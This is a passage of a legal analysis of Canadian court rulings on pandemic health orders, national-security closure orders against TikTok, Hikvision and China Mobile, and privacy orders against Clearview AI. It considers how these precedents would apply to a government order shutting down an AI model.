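The appeal court found that Henry had decided which places could open and which had to close using epidemiological data and her own assessment, which was backed by provincial, national and international data. It saw "absolutely no basis in the record" for the claim that she had closed churches because they were religious (BIV, 2022). The lower-court judge had stressed that she decided "in the face of significant uncertainty" and needed highly specialised expertise, according to *Canadian Province's Limits On Worship Services Are Upheld* (2021). He also noted that she had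 consulted religious leaders about the effects on their congregations.

The British Columbia court used a more deferential test than the Manitoba court. Under *Doré v. Barreau du Québec* (2012), a judge reviewing an official's decision asks whether it struck a reasonable balance between Charter rights and the aims of the statute. The Manitoba judge had used the ordinary section 1 test because a minister had to approve the orders and they applied to everybody, like legislation. The choice of test probably made no difference, since the British Columbia court also applied the section 1 test as an alternative and found that the ban met it.

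The government lost part of the same litigation, though. The first judge declared Henry's orders of no force so far as they infringed the right to hold outdoor protests, and the province did not appeal. Manitoba's limit of five people outdoors, made for the same disease in the same winter, was upheld. Because no appeal court reviewed the British Columbia declaration, it offers only limited support for broader conclusions, but it shows that a province could lose on the Charter in the middle of a pandemic.

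The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear appeals in *Beaudoin* in August 2023 and in *Gateway* in March 2024. It did not rule on the merits of either case.

### Alberta's orders and the wrong decision-maker

In *Ingram v Alberta (Chief Medical Officer of Health)* (2023), the Court of King's Bench of Alberta accepted the government's arguments about science and rights but ruled against it. A business owner, two Baptist churches and two other people had challenged Alberta's orders on gatherings, masks, closures and quarantine. The province's Public Health Act gave the power to make such orders to the Chief Medical Officer of Health, Dr. Deena Hinshaw, or a delegate the Act allowed.

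Justice Barbara Romaine found that Hinshaw made recommendations, cabinet and its committees made the final decisions, and Hinshaw then put those decisions into orders. The Act did not let her delegate the decisions to cabinet, so the orders were ultra vires.

The challengers had raised this point only near the end of the hearing. It became more prominent after the same court decided *CM v Alberta* (2022), where another judge held that Hinshaw's order lifting a school mask requirement had "merely implemented" a cabinet committee's decision. As Hardcastle (2023) points out, the people who sued in *CM* thought the government had done too little, while those in *Ingram* thought it had done too much. Both won on the same ground, so the rule does not favour people who want fewer restrictions.

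Romaine added that the orders would have been constitutional if Hinshaw had made them herself, and that any limits on Charter rights were "amply and demonstrably justified". She repeated an Ontario judge's remark that a court is not an "armchair epidemiologist", and asked only whether the officials could reasonably have acted as they did and whether their actions had scientific support.

The judge considered Alberta's orders justified but struck them down because elected ministers had chosen them, and the legislature had given that decision to a doctor. This may seem odd, since ministers answer to voters and Hinshaw did not, but people obeying a health order were entitled to assume that a doctor had decided it was necessary. Political involvement was lawful in Manitoba because the Act required the minister to approve Roussin's orders and Roussin still made the decision. Alberta's legislature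 could have written its Act to let cabinet decide.

### Statute, evidence or the kind of danger?

*Ingram* was decided entirely on the wording of the statute, and the convoy proclamation failed largely because of the wording of the Emergencies Act. But a government can satisfy a strict statute. Manitoba's Act required a reasonable belief that there was a "serious and immediate threat" and that special measures were needed to deal with it, and it prohibited any restriction greater than was reasonably necessary. Those requirements are not obviously easier to satisfy than the Emergencies Act's. The churches' statutory challenge failed because the province could show that milder rules had not worked.

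Evidence explains more of the results on the Charter. Manitoba won even though prominent scientists testified against it, because the official who made the orders had credible advice that supported the decision and could defend it under cross-examination. In February 2022, an intelligence agency's assessment went against the federal cabinet's decision, and cabinet had no written alternative to that assessment.

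The kind of danger also matters, and *Taylor* singles out health emergencies for deference. I would not read this as a special rule for disease, because an epidemic also produces unusually good evidence. Officials can count cases and hospital beds every day, and can see within weeks whether an order is working. Threats of political violence, and many other dangers a government might want to prevent, don't produce comparable evidence.

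### When experts disagree about the danger itself

No Canadian court has applied these cases to an AI system, but parts of their reasoning would apply. Suppose a government suspends an AI model because its advisers believe the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and outside researchers think the advisers have misread the tests. A judge following *Gateway* and *Ingram* would probably ask whether the government had credible technical support when it made the order, and whether the order fitted that advice, rather than try to decide which experts are right.

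The government's legal position would still be less certain than Manitoba's was. The experts in *Gateway* disagreed about how to respond to a disease that was already filling hospitals, whereas experts on an AI model might disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. The pandemic rulings offer little guidance on that kind of disagreement. Under *Taylor*, a government may act before the science is settled, but it must still produce evidence of the danger.

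The design of the order would also matter. Manitoba had tried milder restrictions first, kept its orders short and reviewed them as the figures changed. A government could likewise disable a model's riskiest functions before shutting it down, or explain why there was no time. It could also exempt a hospital that depends on the model, much as Newfoundland and Labrador let some mourners enter the province. Courts gave officials latitude in the first weeks of the pandemic, but such latitude should shrink with time. If the government renews the order six months later on the same thin evidence, it will find it harder to explain why it has not learned more.

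Under *Ingram*, if a statute gives a power to a technical regulator, ministers cannot choose the outcome and have the regulator sign the order. A provider could have such an order set aside even if every expert in the case agreed that the model was dangerous.

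## TikTok, Hikvision and China Mobile: orders to close technology businesses

The federal cabinet can close a foreign company's Canadian business without declaring an emergency. Since 2021 it has issued such orders against three businesses with Chinese parent companies: China Mobile's Canadian phone company, TikTok's Canadian arm and Hikvision's Canadian security camera business. These are the closest Canadian parallels to an order shutting down an AI provider. All three companies challenged the orders in the Federal Court. Judges refused to suspend two of the orders while the challenges continued, and the government asked the court to set aside the third.

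### A power that needs no emergency

The power comes from the Government of Canada's *Investment Canada Act* (2024), which covers investments by people and companies from outside Canada. Opening a new business counts as an investment, and the foreign owner must notify the government beforehand or within 30 days afterwards. The Minister of Industry then has 45 days to begin a national security review, which works like this:

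1. If the minister considers that the investment "could be injurious to national security", she must order a further review. She consults the public safety minister first. The company can respond and offer binding promises, called undertakings. Since 2024 the minister has also been able to impose interim conditions during the review.
2. If she is satisfied that the investment would not be injurious, or that undertakings would remove the danger, she ends the review. If she is satisfied that it "would be injurious", or cannot tell, she refers it to the Governor in Council (GIC).
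3. Under section 25.4 of the *Investment Canada Act*, the GIC may then make whatever order about the investment it thinks national security calls for. The section mentions blocking an investment, attaching conditions and forcing a sale, but only as examples.

None of this requires an urgent situation or a gap in other laws. The GIC does not have to consult the provinces or win a vote in Parliament, and its order does not expire after 30 days. The minister must tell two national security oversight bodies about the order, but the industry department's *National security decisions* page notes that she can choose whether to announce it publicly.

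The GIC also has much more latitude than it had in the convoy case. The *Emergencies Act* required reasonable grounds to believe that a defined threat existed, while the *Investment Canada Act* does not define national security and lets the GIC act even when the minister cannot determine whether the investment would do any harm. The *Investment Canada Act* makes these orders final "except for judicial review", so a court can still review whether an order was reasonable, but the government should find that test easier to pass than it did in the convoy case.

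The power has two limits that would matter for AI. It does not apply to investments by Canadians, so the government could not use it to close a Canadian-owned AI provider. It also depends on when the company notified the government. An American provider might open an office in Toronto, file on time and hear nothing for 45 days. If its model turned out to be dangerous three years later, the government would normally need a different power. A company that never files gets no such protection, because the 45 days start only when it files.

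Closure orders are unusual. Wolters Kluwer's *Canadian Foreign Investment Law*, an overview by practising lawyers, counts 1,138 filings in the year to March 2025, of which 16 led to a further review order. Eleven of the 16 involved Chinese investors. Of those, five ended with undertakings, four with the investor withdrawing, one with an ordered sale and one with unconditional approval.

| Company | The order | Challenge filed | Request to suspend the order | What happened to the challenge |
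|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 6 August 2021: sell the Canadian business or wind it up within 90 days | 7 September 2021 | Refused in December 2021 | Still in dispute over documents in October 2023 |
| TikTok | November 2024: wind up the Canadian business | 5 December 2024 | Made with the challenge | Order set aside by agreement on 21 January 2026 |
| Hikvision | 27 June 2025: stop operating at once and wind up within 120 days | 7 July 2025 | Refused in September 2025 | Company dropped it on 21 April 2026 |

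### China Mobile and the word "may"

China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned company, began operating in Canada in 2016. Its subsidiary resold services from Telus, a Canadian carrier, mostly to people with ties to both countries. It did not notify the Canadian government until October 2020, after officials had contacted it.

The order set out three risks, which the Federal Court quoted in *China Mobile Communications Group Co., Ltd. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2021): China Mobile and its affiliates might be subject to a foreign government's influence, might disrupt critical telecommunications networks, and might gain access to sensitive data that could be used for espionage or military purposes.

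China Mobile argued that the government had too little evidence and had considered matters unrelated to security. It also argued that the GIC had applied the wrong test, because the minister had to be satisfied that the investment "would be" injurious, but each risk was described as something the company "may" do. The government replied that the order expressly stated that the minister was satisfied the investment would be injurious. Chief Justice Paul Crampton considered the question serious and left it for the full hearing.

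Both sides have a point. A risk can itself be an injury, just as a bank with a faulty vault lock is less secure today even if nobody ever robs it. But if any possibility of misuse is enough, it is hard to see what "would" adds to "could", the word Parliament chose for the earlier decision to start a review.

China Mobile then asked for the material behind the order, and the government withheld it as cabinet confidences. The Federal Court of Appeal, in *China Mobile* (2023), upheld the refusal. It also held that the company could not get the minister's papers, because it had challenged only the GIC's order and not the minister's decision to refer the investment. A future challenger would be wise to challenge both decisions. The order was more than two years old by then, and the appeal judges had not been asked whether it was lawful.

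### TikTok's offices and the TikTok app

TikTok's Canadian company handled marketing, advertising and work with the platform's video creators. When the Government of Canada (2024) announced the wind-up, it said it would "act decisively when investments threaten our national security", but did not disclose its specific reasons. Public concern about TikTok had centred on Chinese laws that compel organisations to help with intelligence gathering.

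The order did not affect the app, so Canadians could keep using it and posting videos. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, describes the company's work as promoting the app. TikTok (2024) reported more than 14 million Canadian users a month.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *Canadian TikTok Ban Called Off* (2026) that closing the offices weakened privacy enforcement and cost cultural groups millions of dollars, while the app remained available without restriction. This is a strong objection if the government was worried about users' data, which the app collects whether or not TikTok has an office in Toronto. Closing the offices would make more sense if the government was worried about what TikTok's staff might do in Canada, but it never said that it was.

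TikTok told the court that the decision was "unreasonable" and "driven by improper purposes", according to the Canadian Press' *TikTok files legal challenge of federal government's shutdown order* (2024). It also said the government had not properly engaged with the company or responded to the undertakings it offered. Playback's *TikTok Canada challenges government shutdown order* reports that TikTok asked for the order to be paused during the challenge. The two sides spent much of 2025 extending deadlines. TikTok's offices stayed open, but the company withdrew its sponsorship of the Juno Awards and the Toronto International Film Festival because of the order.

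On 19 January 2026 the government told the court that it had agreed with TikTok to have the order set aside. Justice Russel Zinn set it aside two days later and sent the matter back to the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, for a new review. BetaKit's *Court allows TikTok to continue operating in Canada, for now* notes that his short judgment gave no reasons. As Geist points out, the court never examined the merits, although some early reports suggested that it had overturned the government's decision. The result therefore does not establish how far the power extends.

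The agreement came shortly after Prime Minister Mark Carney returned from China with a trade deal. The Canadian Press' *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa's shutdown order for TikTok* (2026) reports that Joly's office had not yet said whether the two were connected. The timing suggests a connection, but the government may also have doubted that it could defend an order it had barely explained publicly.

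On 9 March, sixteen months after the original order, Joly allowed the business to stay. *Minister Joly's statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists what TikTok promised in return: new controls on access to Canadians' data, stronger protection for minors, and an independent monitor to check who can access the data. These promises apply to the app, so they may well do more to address the privacy concern than closing the offices would have.

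In a similar earlier case, the cabinet ordered O-Net, a Hong Kong-based company, to sell its controlling interest in ITF Technologies of Montreal in July 2015. O-Net went to court a month later, as Mondaq's *Back to the drawing board* recounts, and the order was set aside for a new review. According to a minister's answer in the House of Commons, available on openparliament.ca, that review ended with an order with measures to protect national security, and O-Net kept ITF. In both cases a new prime minister had taken office before the second decision, so a change of policy may explain the results better than pressure from the courts.

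### Hikvision's cameras

Hikvision makes security cameras and other surveillance equipment, and a Chinese government body indirectly held 41.12% of its voting shares. Its Canadian business opened in 2015 but did not notify the government until November 2024, again after officials had contacted it. The review lasted until June 2025. Hikvision answered several requests for information, offered undertakings and made its case to officials in person.

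Hikvision also received a summary of the government's concerns, which the Federal Court reproduced in *Hikvision Canada Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025). Officials thought that the company's ties to the Chinese state, and the laws it had to obey, made its technology and data vulnerable to exploitation, so more sales in Canada would increase the risk of espionage.

The Hikvision order required the company to cancel its sales, end customer support and dismiss its staff. But it did not require anyone to remove installed cameras, and other suppliers could keep selling Hikvision products. The government separately banned federal departments from buying or using them.

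Hikvision called the order disproportionate and unsupported by the facts. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Hikvision challenges government's national security order*, the company also said officials had focused too much on its parent company's country of origin and had not allowed for ways to reduce the risk.

On 5 July, eight days after the order, the Attorney General agreed that Hikvision could resume business until a judge decided whether to suspend the order. In September the judge decided only that the order should stay in force during the case, although Reuters described her ruling as upholding it. Hikvision told Reuters that it also planned to seek arbitration under an investment treaty. It dropped the court challenge the following April, before any judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

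### How a judge decides whether to suspend an order

Challenging an order in court does not automatically suspend it. Unless the government agrees to wait, the company needs a stay, and to get one it must pass the test that the Supreme Court set out in *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1994).

- **Serious issue.** The owner must have an argument that is neither frivolous nor vexatious. He does, because the inspector may have made a mistake. The judge takes only a preliminary look at the merits.
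- **Irreparable harm.** He must show that he will suffer harm that money cannot measure or that nobody can repair later. Losing his regular customers for good might qualify. The kind of harm matters here, and its size comes into the next step.
- **Balance of convenience.** The judge compares the harm to the owner if the restaurant stays closed with the harm to the public if it reopens. A possible gas explosion would weigh heavily.

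The judge also asks whether a stay would be just and equitable in all the circumstances, so the owner's conduct can count against granting one.

In the two cases that reached a ruling, the companies passed the first two steps but lost on the balance of convenience. The Attorney General conceded the first two steps in Hikvision's case.

### Why national security outweighed the companies' losses

The government starts the third step with an advantage. Under *RJR-MacDonald*, when a public authority is enforcing a valid law, a judge should usually assume that stopping the authority would harm the public, and should avoid asking whether the harm would really occur, because that would mean inquiring into "whether the government is governing well". The Federal Court of Appeal applied this approach to the Investment Canada Act in *US Steel* (2010). National security further strengthens the government's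 side.

Hikvision tried to reduce that weight by arguing that a stay would affect only one company. Courts have said that exempting a few people from a law usually does less harm than suspending it for everyone. Justice Angela Furlanetto rejected the comparison because none of the cases Hikvision cited involved national security. She was probably right. Exempting one restaurant in a thousand from a sprinkler requirement for a few months makes little difference, but Hikvision was the only source of the risk that its order addressed.

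The government did produce some evidence. In the China Mobile case, Chief Justice Crampton relied on public reports from Canadian security agencies and a decision by the United States telecommunications regulator. He disregarded views from unnamed experts and would not accept claims about Chinese law without expert evidence. Furlanetto was more willing to rely on reports by outside researchers. One report described Hikvision as a leading partner in a database of software flaws run by China's Ministry of State Security. Hikvision's executives said that the company had no access to customers' data and had never received a request for it from a foreign government. Furlanetto said that the security review had already considered such arguments and that reassessing them was not her role.

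A company can lose on the balance of convenience because of a danger it says does not exist, and it must wait for the full hearing to prove that. This is defensible if the hearing comes quickly, but much harder on a company that has to close first and wait a year or more.

The companies' evidence was also incomplete. China Mobile provided no statement from any executive or employee, so Crampton had to infer its losses from the order itself. Hikvision's evidence was stronger, and Furlanetto gave its losses more weight. She accepted that it would lose sales and staff, and that customers would lose its security updates. But it had not put its lost sales in the context of its wider finances or produced full details of its leases. She also noted that distributors had placed new orders once Hikvision reopened in July, which suggested that its business could recover. That inference seems a little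 unfair, because Hikvision had been closed for only eight days and might not recover from a year's closure.

Hikvision also argued that it could not be very dangerous if the government had let it trade for more than two months under a temporary agreement. Furlanetto admitted that this gave her "some pause". But she did not have a copy of the agreement, a stay would have lasted much longer, and Hikvision had not tried to speed up the main case. There is also a practical reason to be cautious about the argument, since the government will stop making temporary agreements if courts treat every one as proof that there is no danger.

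Finally, both companies had operated for years without notifying the government. Furlanetto said she would have refused the stay for this reason even if the harms had been equal. But both judges had found that the public interest outweighed the companies' losses, so a company that had followed the rules would probably have lost too.

### The attempt to suspend the 2022 emergency measures

On Friday, 18 February 2022, while the convoy measures were in force, Canadian Frontline Nurses and its director Kristen Nagle challenged the emergency proclamation and asked for a stay of the measures. The court held a scheduling conference on Tuesday the 22nd and set the hearing for Friday the 25th. By then the government had revoked the emergency. Justice Richard Mosley dismissed the stay request as moot on 1 March in *Canadian Frontline Nurses v. Attorney General of Canada* (2022).

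He added that it had been "doomed to failure from the outset". Nagle had no evidence that a bank had frozen her accounts, only statements from unidentified protesters that theirs had been frozen. Mosley also applied the presumption that validly enacted measures serve the public, and said a court would not decide on an inadequate record whether they were lawful.

Nearly two years later, with a much fuller record, the same judge held that the proclamation was unreasonable. A failed request for a stay is therefore weak evidence that an order is lawful. Even a protester whose accounts had been frozen might have struggled to get a stay in February 2022, because the documents that later did the most damage to the government's case were not yet public.

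Nagle also faced a stricter first step than China Mobile or Hikvision did. She had to show that she was likely to win, not just that she had a serious argument, because the stay would in effect have given her what she wanted from the whole case. A 30-day emergency will usually be over before the full hearing, but a stay of a permanent closure order leaves more to decide, since the company must still close if it loses. An AI provider might therefore face a stricter test if the government shut its system down for a month than if the shutdown had no end date.

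### Getting relief in time

The three companies gained time by dealing with the government. The minister gave China Mobile about two extra months to comply, the Attorney General let Hikvision reopen for ten weeks, and TikTok kept its offices until it reached a settlement. China Mobile's deadline to close was 5 January 2022, two weeks before the court was due to hear its request for documents.

Crampton accepted that refusing a stay can make a later victory less useful. But under earlier rulings, that is not a separate reason to grant a stay, even if refusing it leaves nothing for the court to decide. He thought that China Mobile could reopen if it won, and that many customers would return. An AI provider may find it harder to win back customers. If a court restores its model after a year, competitors may have released several better ones, and its customers may have rebuilt their products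 around them.

A provider would have a better chance if it could show harm to others. Either side may rely on the public interest, so a provider could file evidence from a hospital that uses its model to read scans and has no replacement ready. Hikvision made a similar argument, warning that cameras without security updates would be easier to hack, but it did not show whether anyone else could support them.

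The provider could also ask for a partial stay, perhaps offering to stop taking new customers and disable the function that worries the government while keeping the hospital's service running until the hearing. The judge would then have a smaller risk to weigh, though the provider would still have to persuade her that the remaining service was safe. It should also ask for an early hearing. Furlanetto was surprised that Hikvision had not asked for one, and she put the case on a managed timetable when she refused the stay.

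## Clearview AI: court review of orders against an AI company

The investment cases against TikTok, Hikvision and China Mobile ended or stalled before any judge decided whether the government's order was lawful. But courts in two provinces have fully reviewed orders against Clearview AI, a private American company that sells facial recognition software, mainly to police forces and other government agencies. Provincial privacy commissioners made those orders under ordinary privacy statutes, so they did not have to show an emergency. Clearview still argued that Canadian law did not reach it, that it could not comply, and that the law limited its freedom of expression. A foreign AI provider would probably raise the same objections to an emergency order.

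### How the system works and what the orders required

Justice Iyer describes Clearview's technology in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), her judgment for a unanimous British Columbia Court of Appeal. A program called a crawler searches public web pages, including those on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and copies the faces it finds along with each page's title and link. Clearview's software measures each face and turns the measurements into a numerical identifier, or vector. When a police officer uploads a photograph of a suspect, the system returns stored images whose vectors match, with links to their source pages. Clearview had more than three billion images by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023. It keeps them indefinitely and did not ask the people in them for consent.

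The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec began a joint investigation of Clearview AI in early 2020. Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* notes that the company had given trial accounts to the RCMP and to the Calgary and Edmonton police. Clearview left the Canadian market that July, during the investigation. In February 2021 the commissioners reported that Clearview had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions.

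Clearview refused to stop collecting Canadians' images or to delete those it had. The federal commissioner could not force it to, because he has no power to make orders, as the law professor Teresa Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*. The three provincial commissioners do have that power, and each used it. The British Columbia and Alberta orders, both from December 2021, told Clearview to:

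1. stop offering its facial recognition service to clients in the province;
2. stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial measurements of people there;
3. delete the images and measurements it already held.

The British Columbia order covered only data collected without consent and required only "best efforts" on the second and third points. Alberta's order had no such qualification.

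### Jurisdiction over a company that had left

A province can regulate an outside company only if the company's activities have a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Clearview said it had none because it was an American company and no longer had Canadian clients. A British Columbia Supreme Court judge rejected this argument in December 2024, and the appeal court agreed with her in February 2026.

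British Columbia's law clearly applied to Clearview before July 2020, because the company had been marketing its service there. Clearview objected that one free trial should not put a company under the province's law forever. Iyer replied that a regulator can still make orders about what a company did while it was in the province, including orders that govern its future conduct.

The later period was harder to assess because by then Clearview was only collecting images. The company called its collection in British Columbia incidental, since its crawler gathers images regardless of where people live. The court instead found that access to the province was essential to Clearview, because its business depends on gathering faces from everywhere and the company said it could not leave British Columbia out. The judges gave little weight to the location of servers, which had mattered more in a 2004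 ruling about music downloads.

Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench of Alberta had reached the same result in May 2025. He inferred that some of the images came from servers in Alberta. He also relied on Clearview's earlier marketing to Alberta police, which the company could resume, and on the fact that the order concerned Albertans' personal information.

Clearview warned that on this reasoning a single photograph of one British Columbian would bring a company anywhere in the world under the province's law. Iyer said the case before her was different because it involved billions of images and no known limit on collection. That leaves unclear how small a connection would be enough, but a large AI provider is unlikely to be near the minimum. A company that trains a model on the public web and sells it to Canadians has both kinds of connection that the courts found in Clearview's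 case.

A federal order would face even less difficulty on this point, because the territorial limit in these cases applies to provinces and Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad. Courts presume that Parliament has not done so unless the statute indicates otherwise, so a provider could still argue that a particular federal power does not cover conduct abroad.

### Whether the orders were reasonable

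Both provinces' statutes generally require a company to get consent before it uses personal information, except for information from certain public sources, such as magazines, books and newspapers. They also require a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Clearview argued that anything on a public website is publicly available and that helping the police is a reasonable purpose.

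The commissioners had rejected both arguments, and the courts reviewed those findings for reasonableness. British Columbia's commissioner had distinguished social media from newspapers because users can change or remove what they post. The appeal court added that users write most of the content. Alberta's regulation was more favourable to Clearview because its list of publications began with "including, but not limited to". Feasby still found the commissioner's narrow reading reasonable.

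The commissioners had described the purpose of Clearview's business as the "mass identification and surveillance of individuals by a private entity". They pointed out that people had posted their photographs for unrelated reasons, and that most would never be involved in a crime but could still be harmed by a false match or a data breach. Clearview called these harms speculative. The British Columbia appeal court noted that the commissioner had cited published reports of errors in facial recognition, while Clearview had simply asserted that its technology posed no risk.

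Unlike the convoy proclamation, the orders against Clearview followed a public joint report in which the commissioners set out the company's main arguments, the evidence against them and the reasons for rejecting them. The judges therefore had reasoning to defer to. But the commissioners had taken a year to investigate, and a minister dealing with an urgent danger from an AI model would not have that long.

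### Could Clearview comply?

Clearview told the British Columbia commissioner that it was impossible to stop collecting facial images of people in the province or to find and delete the ones it already had. But in an Illinois lawsuit, it had agreed to take steps to stop acquiring facial data from that state's residents and to block clients from searching their data. When the commissioner asked why it could not do something similar for British Columbia, the company said only that it could not.

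That silence counted heavily against Clearview. The appeal court held that the commissioner could reasonably order "best efforts", which would make Clearview discuss with him what was technically possible. Clearview argued that the phrase was too vague to enforce. The court answered that regulators often use it in privacy orders because the right steps depend on the company.

The court also upheld the stricter wording of Alberta's order. According to Canadian Lawyer, Feasby thought Clearview was itself responsible for being unable to separate Albertans' data from the rest. He gave the company 50 days to report on its progress, including on steps like those in Illinois.

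An AI provider could not count on much sympathy if it argued that its model's design made an order impossible to obey. This seems fair where the company could have foreseen the legal problem, as Clearview could have. It would be harsher on a provider told to remove one dangerous ability from a model within a day, if no engineer knew how to do that without damaging its other abilities. Such a provider should explain the difficulty in detail and offer alternatives, such as blocking certain requests or closing Canadian accounts.

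### Why scraping counted as expression in Alberta

In Alberta, Clearview also argued that the consent rule breached section 2(b) of the Charter. Feasby first had to decide whether automated scraping was expression.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a case about child sexual abuse material, the Supreme Court held that section 2(b) protects possession of expressive material because of its close connection to thought and expression. Feasby extended this to gathering information. He wrote that section 2(b) may protect scraping when it is "part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning", according to extracts reproduced by the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Clearview's bots conveyed nothing to anyone by copying photographs, but the process ended with Clearview giving information to its customers.

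The province then had to justify the limit. Clearview conceded that giving people some control over their personal information was a pressing aim and that requiring consent served it. The dispute was about minimal impairment, which Feasby decided mainly by considering how the rule would apply to Google. Search engines also index pictures of people without their consent, so the commissioner's reading of the rule made ordinary image search unlawful. The commissioner replied that website owners can opt out of Google's index. Feasby accepted that this distinguished Google from Clearview, but the regulation made no such distinction.

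The judge found the limit overbroad because the exception depended on where the information came from, regardless of what a company did with it. Thompson and Lucarini (2025), in *Alberta privacy law provisions limiting scope of “publicly available” information declared unconstitutional*, add that the government had offered no evidence that a blanket rule was necessary. The judge also thought the damage to search engines, which Albertans rely on to find information, outweighed the benefit to privacy.

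He remedied this by deleting the list of magazines, books and newspapers from the regulation. "Publication" now has its ordinary meaning, which he described as "something that has been intentionally made public". A company in Alberta therefore no longer needs consent to use pictures that people post of themselves without privacy settings, as long as its purpose is reasonable.

Clearview's purpose was not, so the order against it stood. Winning the constitutional argument gained the company almost nothing.

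Charter review of a law considers its effect on everyone, as it did for the placard-holders in Ottawa, so a company can have a rule struck down because of what the rule does to Google. A provider could use the same method against an emergency regulation that covered all "advanced AI systems" when only a few were dangerous. The argument would be much weaker against an order that named a single model, because the order would not cover any harmless companies. The provider would have to point to people's harmless uses of that model instead.

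The British Columbia courts did not have to consider any of this. Mondaq reports that Clearview did not pursue its Charter arguments in the British Columbia Supreme Court. On appeal, it argued that the commissioner had failed to address the Charter. The judges replied that courts use the Charter to interpret a statute only where the text is ambiguous. Only one province's courts have ruled on freedom of expression, so the two provinces have not disagreed about it.

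### What the ruling means for training data

Developers often scrape text and images from the web to train large AI models. Sookman thinks Feasby's reasons strongly suggest that developers may do this without consent if people would regard the purpose as reasonable. Scassa thinks it entirely possible that the judge would accept training a generative model as a reasonable purpose. But she points out that Alberta's exception covers only information that people have provided about themselves. A web scrape also picks up what others post about them, including gossip and party photographs.

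The commissioners were stricter with OpenAI. According to *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), a summary by the Alberta commissioner's office, the same four offices concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI's initial development of ChatGPT had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, and OpenAI had begun to take corrective steps.

Whether section 2(b) protects training is a separate question from whether privacy law allows it. On Feasby's reasoning, section 2(b) probably does protect training, because training is part of a process that ends with a model answering people's questions. But training is further from any particular message than Clearview's scraping was, since a model does not usually reproduce the pages it learned from. Another judge might well find that section 2(b) does not reach training, because protecting every step that eventually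 helps someone communicate would also protect building the data centre.

### The appeals

Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision as of 4 June. The OIPC of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* page lists an appeal hearing for 9 October 2026 and no ruling. In Quebec, a court partly granted Clearview's request for confidentiality in March 2025, but DWW, a law firm that wrote about the cases after the British Columbia appeal, found no decision on the order itself.

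Feasby's Charter ruling is therefore the decision of one trial-level judge, under appeal, and courts in other provinces do not have to follow it.

### Which Charter rights a company can claim

Sections 2(b) and 8 protect "everyone", and the Supreme Court has read that word to include companies. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), businesses successfully challenged a law that required their signs to be in French only. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), a newspaper company defeated a federal search of its offices because the law did not require approval by someone impartial.

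A company usually has less privacy than a person. In *R. v. McKinlay Transport* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a tax official's demand for business records was a seizure, but one that was reasonable without a warrant. An AI provider could probably claim section 8 protection for confidential material such as its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The government would answer that safety inspectors need to see the weights, as tax inspectors need to see accounts. The government would have more difficulty obtaining users' conversations, because users have their own privacy interest. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy even in their IP addresses.

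Section 7 of the Charter protects "life, liberty and security of the person", which the Supreme Court held in *Irwin Toy* that only human beings have. A provider therefore cannot use section 7 to protect its business from closure. An executive facing prison for disobeying an order could rely on it, and perhaps so could a patient whose treatment depended on the system. A company on trial, however, can argue that the law it is charged under violates the rights of people. In *R. v. Big M Drug Mart* (1985), a store charged with opening on a Sunday had the law struck down for violating religious freedom, even though the store itself could not hold religious beliefs. A provider prosecuted for breaching an order could make a similar argument about the law behind the order.

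Being foreign does not by itself exclude a company from the Charter. Feasby noted that Clearview had stopped serving Canadian clients, so its expression arguably took place elsewhere. But it could return, and he would treat the law as limiting its expression in Alberta until it left the province permanently. If a company did leave for good, its scraping could keep it subject to Canadian privacy law under the British Columbia ruling, even though it might have lost its Charter claim under Feasby's reasoning.

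### Whose expression is an AI system's answer?

The Supreme Court of Canada has not decided whether section 2(b) of the Charter protects what an AI system produces. A chatbot's answer conveys meaning to its reader, but the Charter protects people and companies, and it is not obvious which person or company, if any, is expressing something.

The provider has a reasonable claim that a chatbot's answers are its expression. It chooses the training data, decides how the model should respond to sensitive questions and adjusts it when the answers are bad. It doesn't write each answer, but a newspaper's owner doesn't write every article either. Feasby's ruling supports the claim because he treated Clearview's service as expressive even though software selects the matches, and a chatbot's answer conveys much more than a list of matching photographs.

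However, the provider does not know what any particular answer will contain and may disagree with it. It is hard to argue that a company is attempting to convey a recipe or a false rumour that it tried to train the model not to produce. Feasby also quoted the scholar Richard Moon's view that free expression matters because "human agency and identity emerge in discourse", which is in some tension with protecting text that no human composed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a boy who had used a companion chatbot, an American judge was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech.

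Providers may also hesitate to make this claim, because a company that calls the answers its own expression will find it harder to disown them when they cause harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small negligence claim and did not involve the Charter, but it shows that a decision-maker may readily attribute a chatbot's statements to the company that uses it.

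Users have the stronger claim. A woman who uses a model to draft a leaflet, then edits it and hands it out, is expressing herself, as she would be with a typewriter. Someone who only reads a model's answers may also be protected, since the Supreme Court said in *Ford* that freedom of expression protects listeners as well as speakers. The judge in *Garcia* allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a provider may not need to show that it is the speaker.

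The government would reply that it is restricting a dangerous tool, regardless of what anyone says with it. Under *Irwin Toy*, if the state's purpose is to control expression, the claimant has little more to prove. If the restriction affects expression only as a side effect, the claimant must connect the activity to one of the reasons for protecting expression, which are seeking truth, taking part in public life and individual self-fulfilment. A student using a model to research an election would easily show that connection, but a company using one to sort invoices might not.

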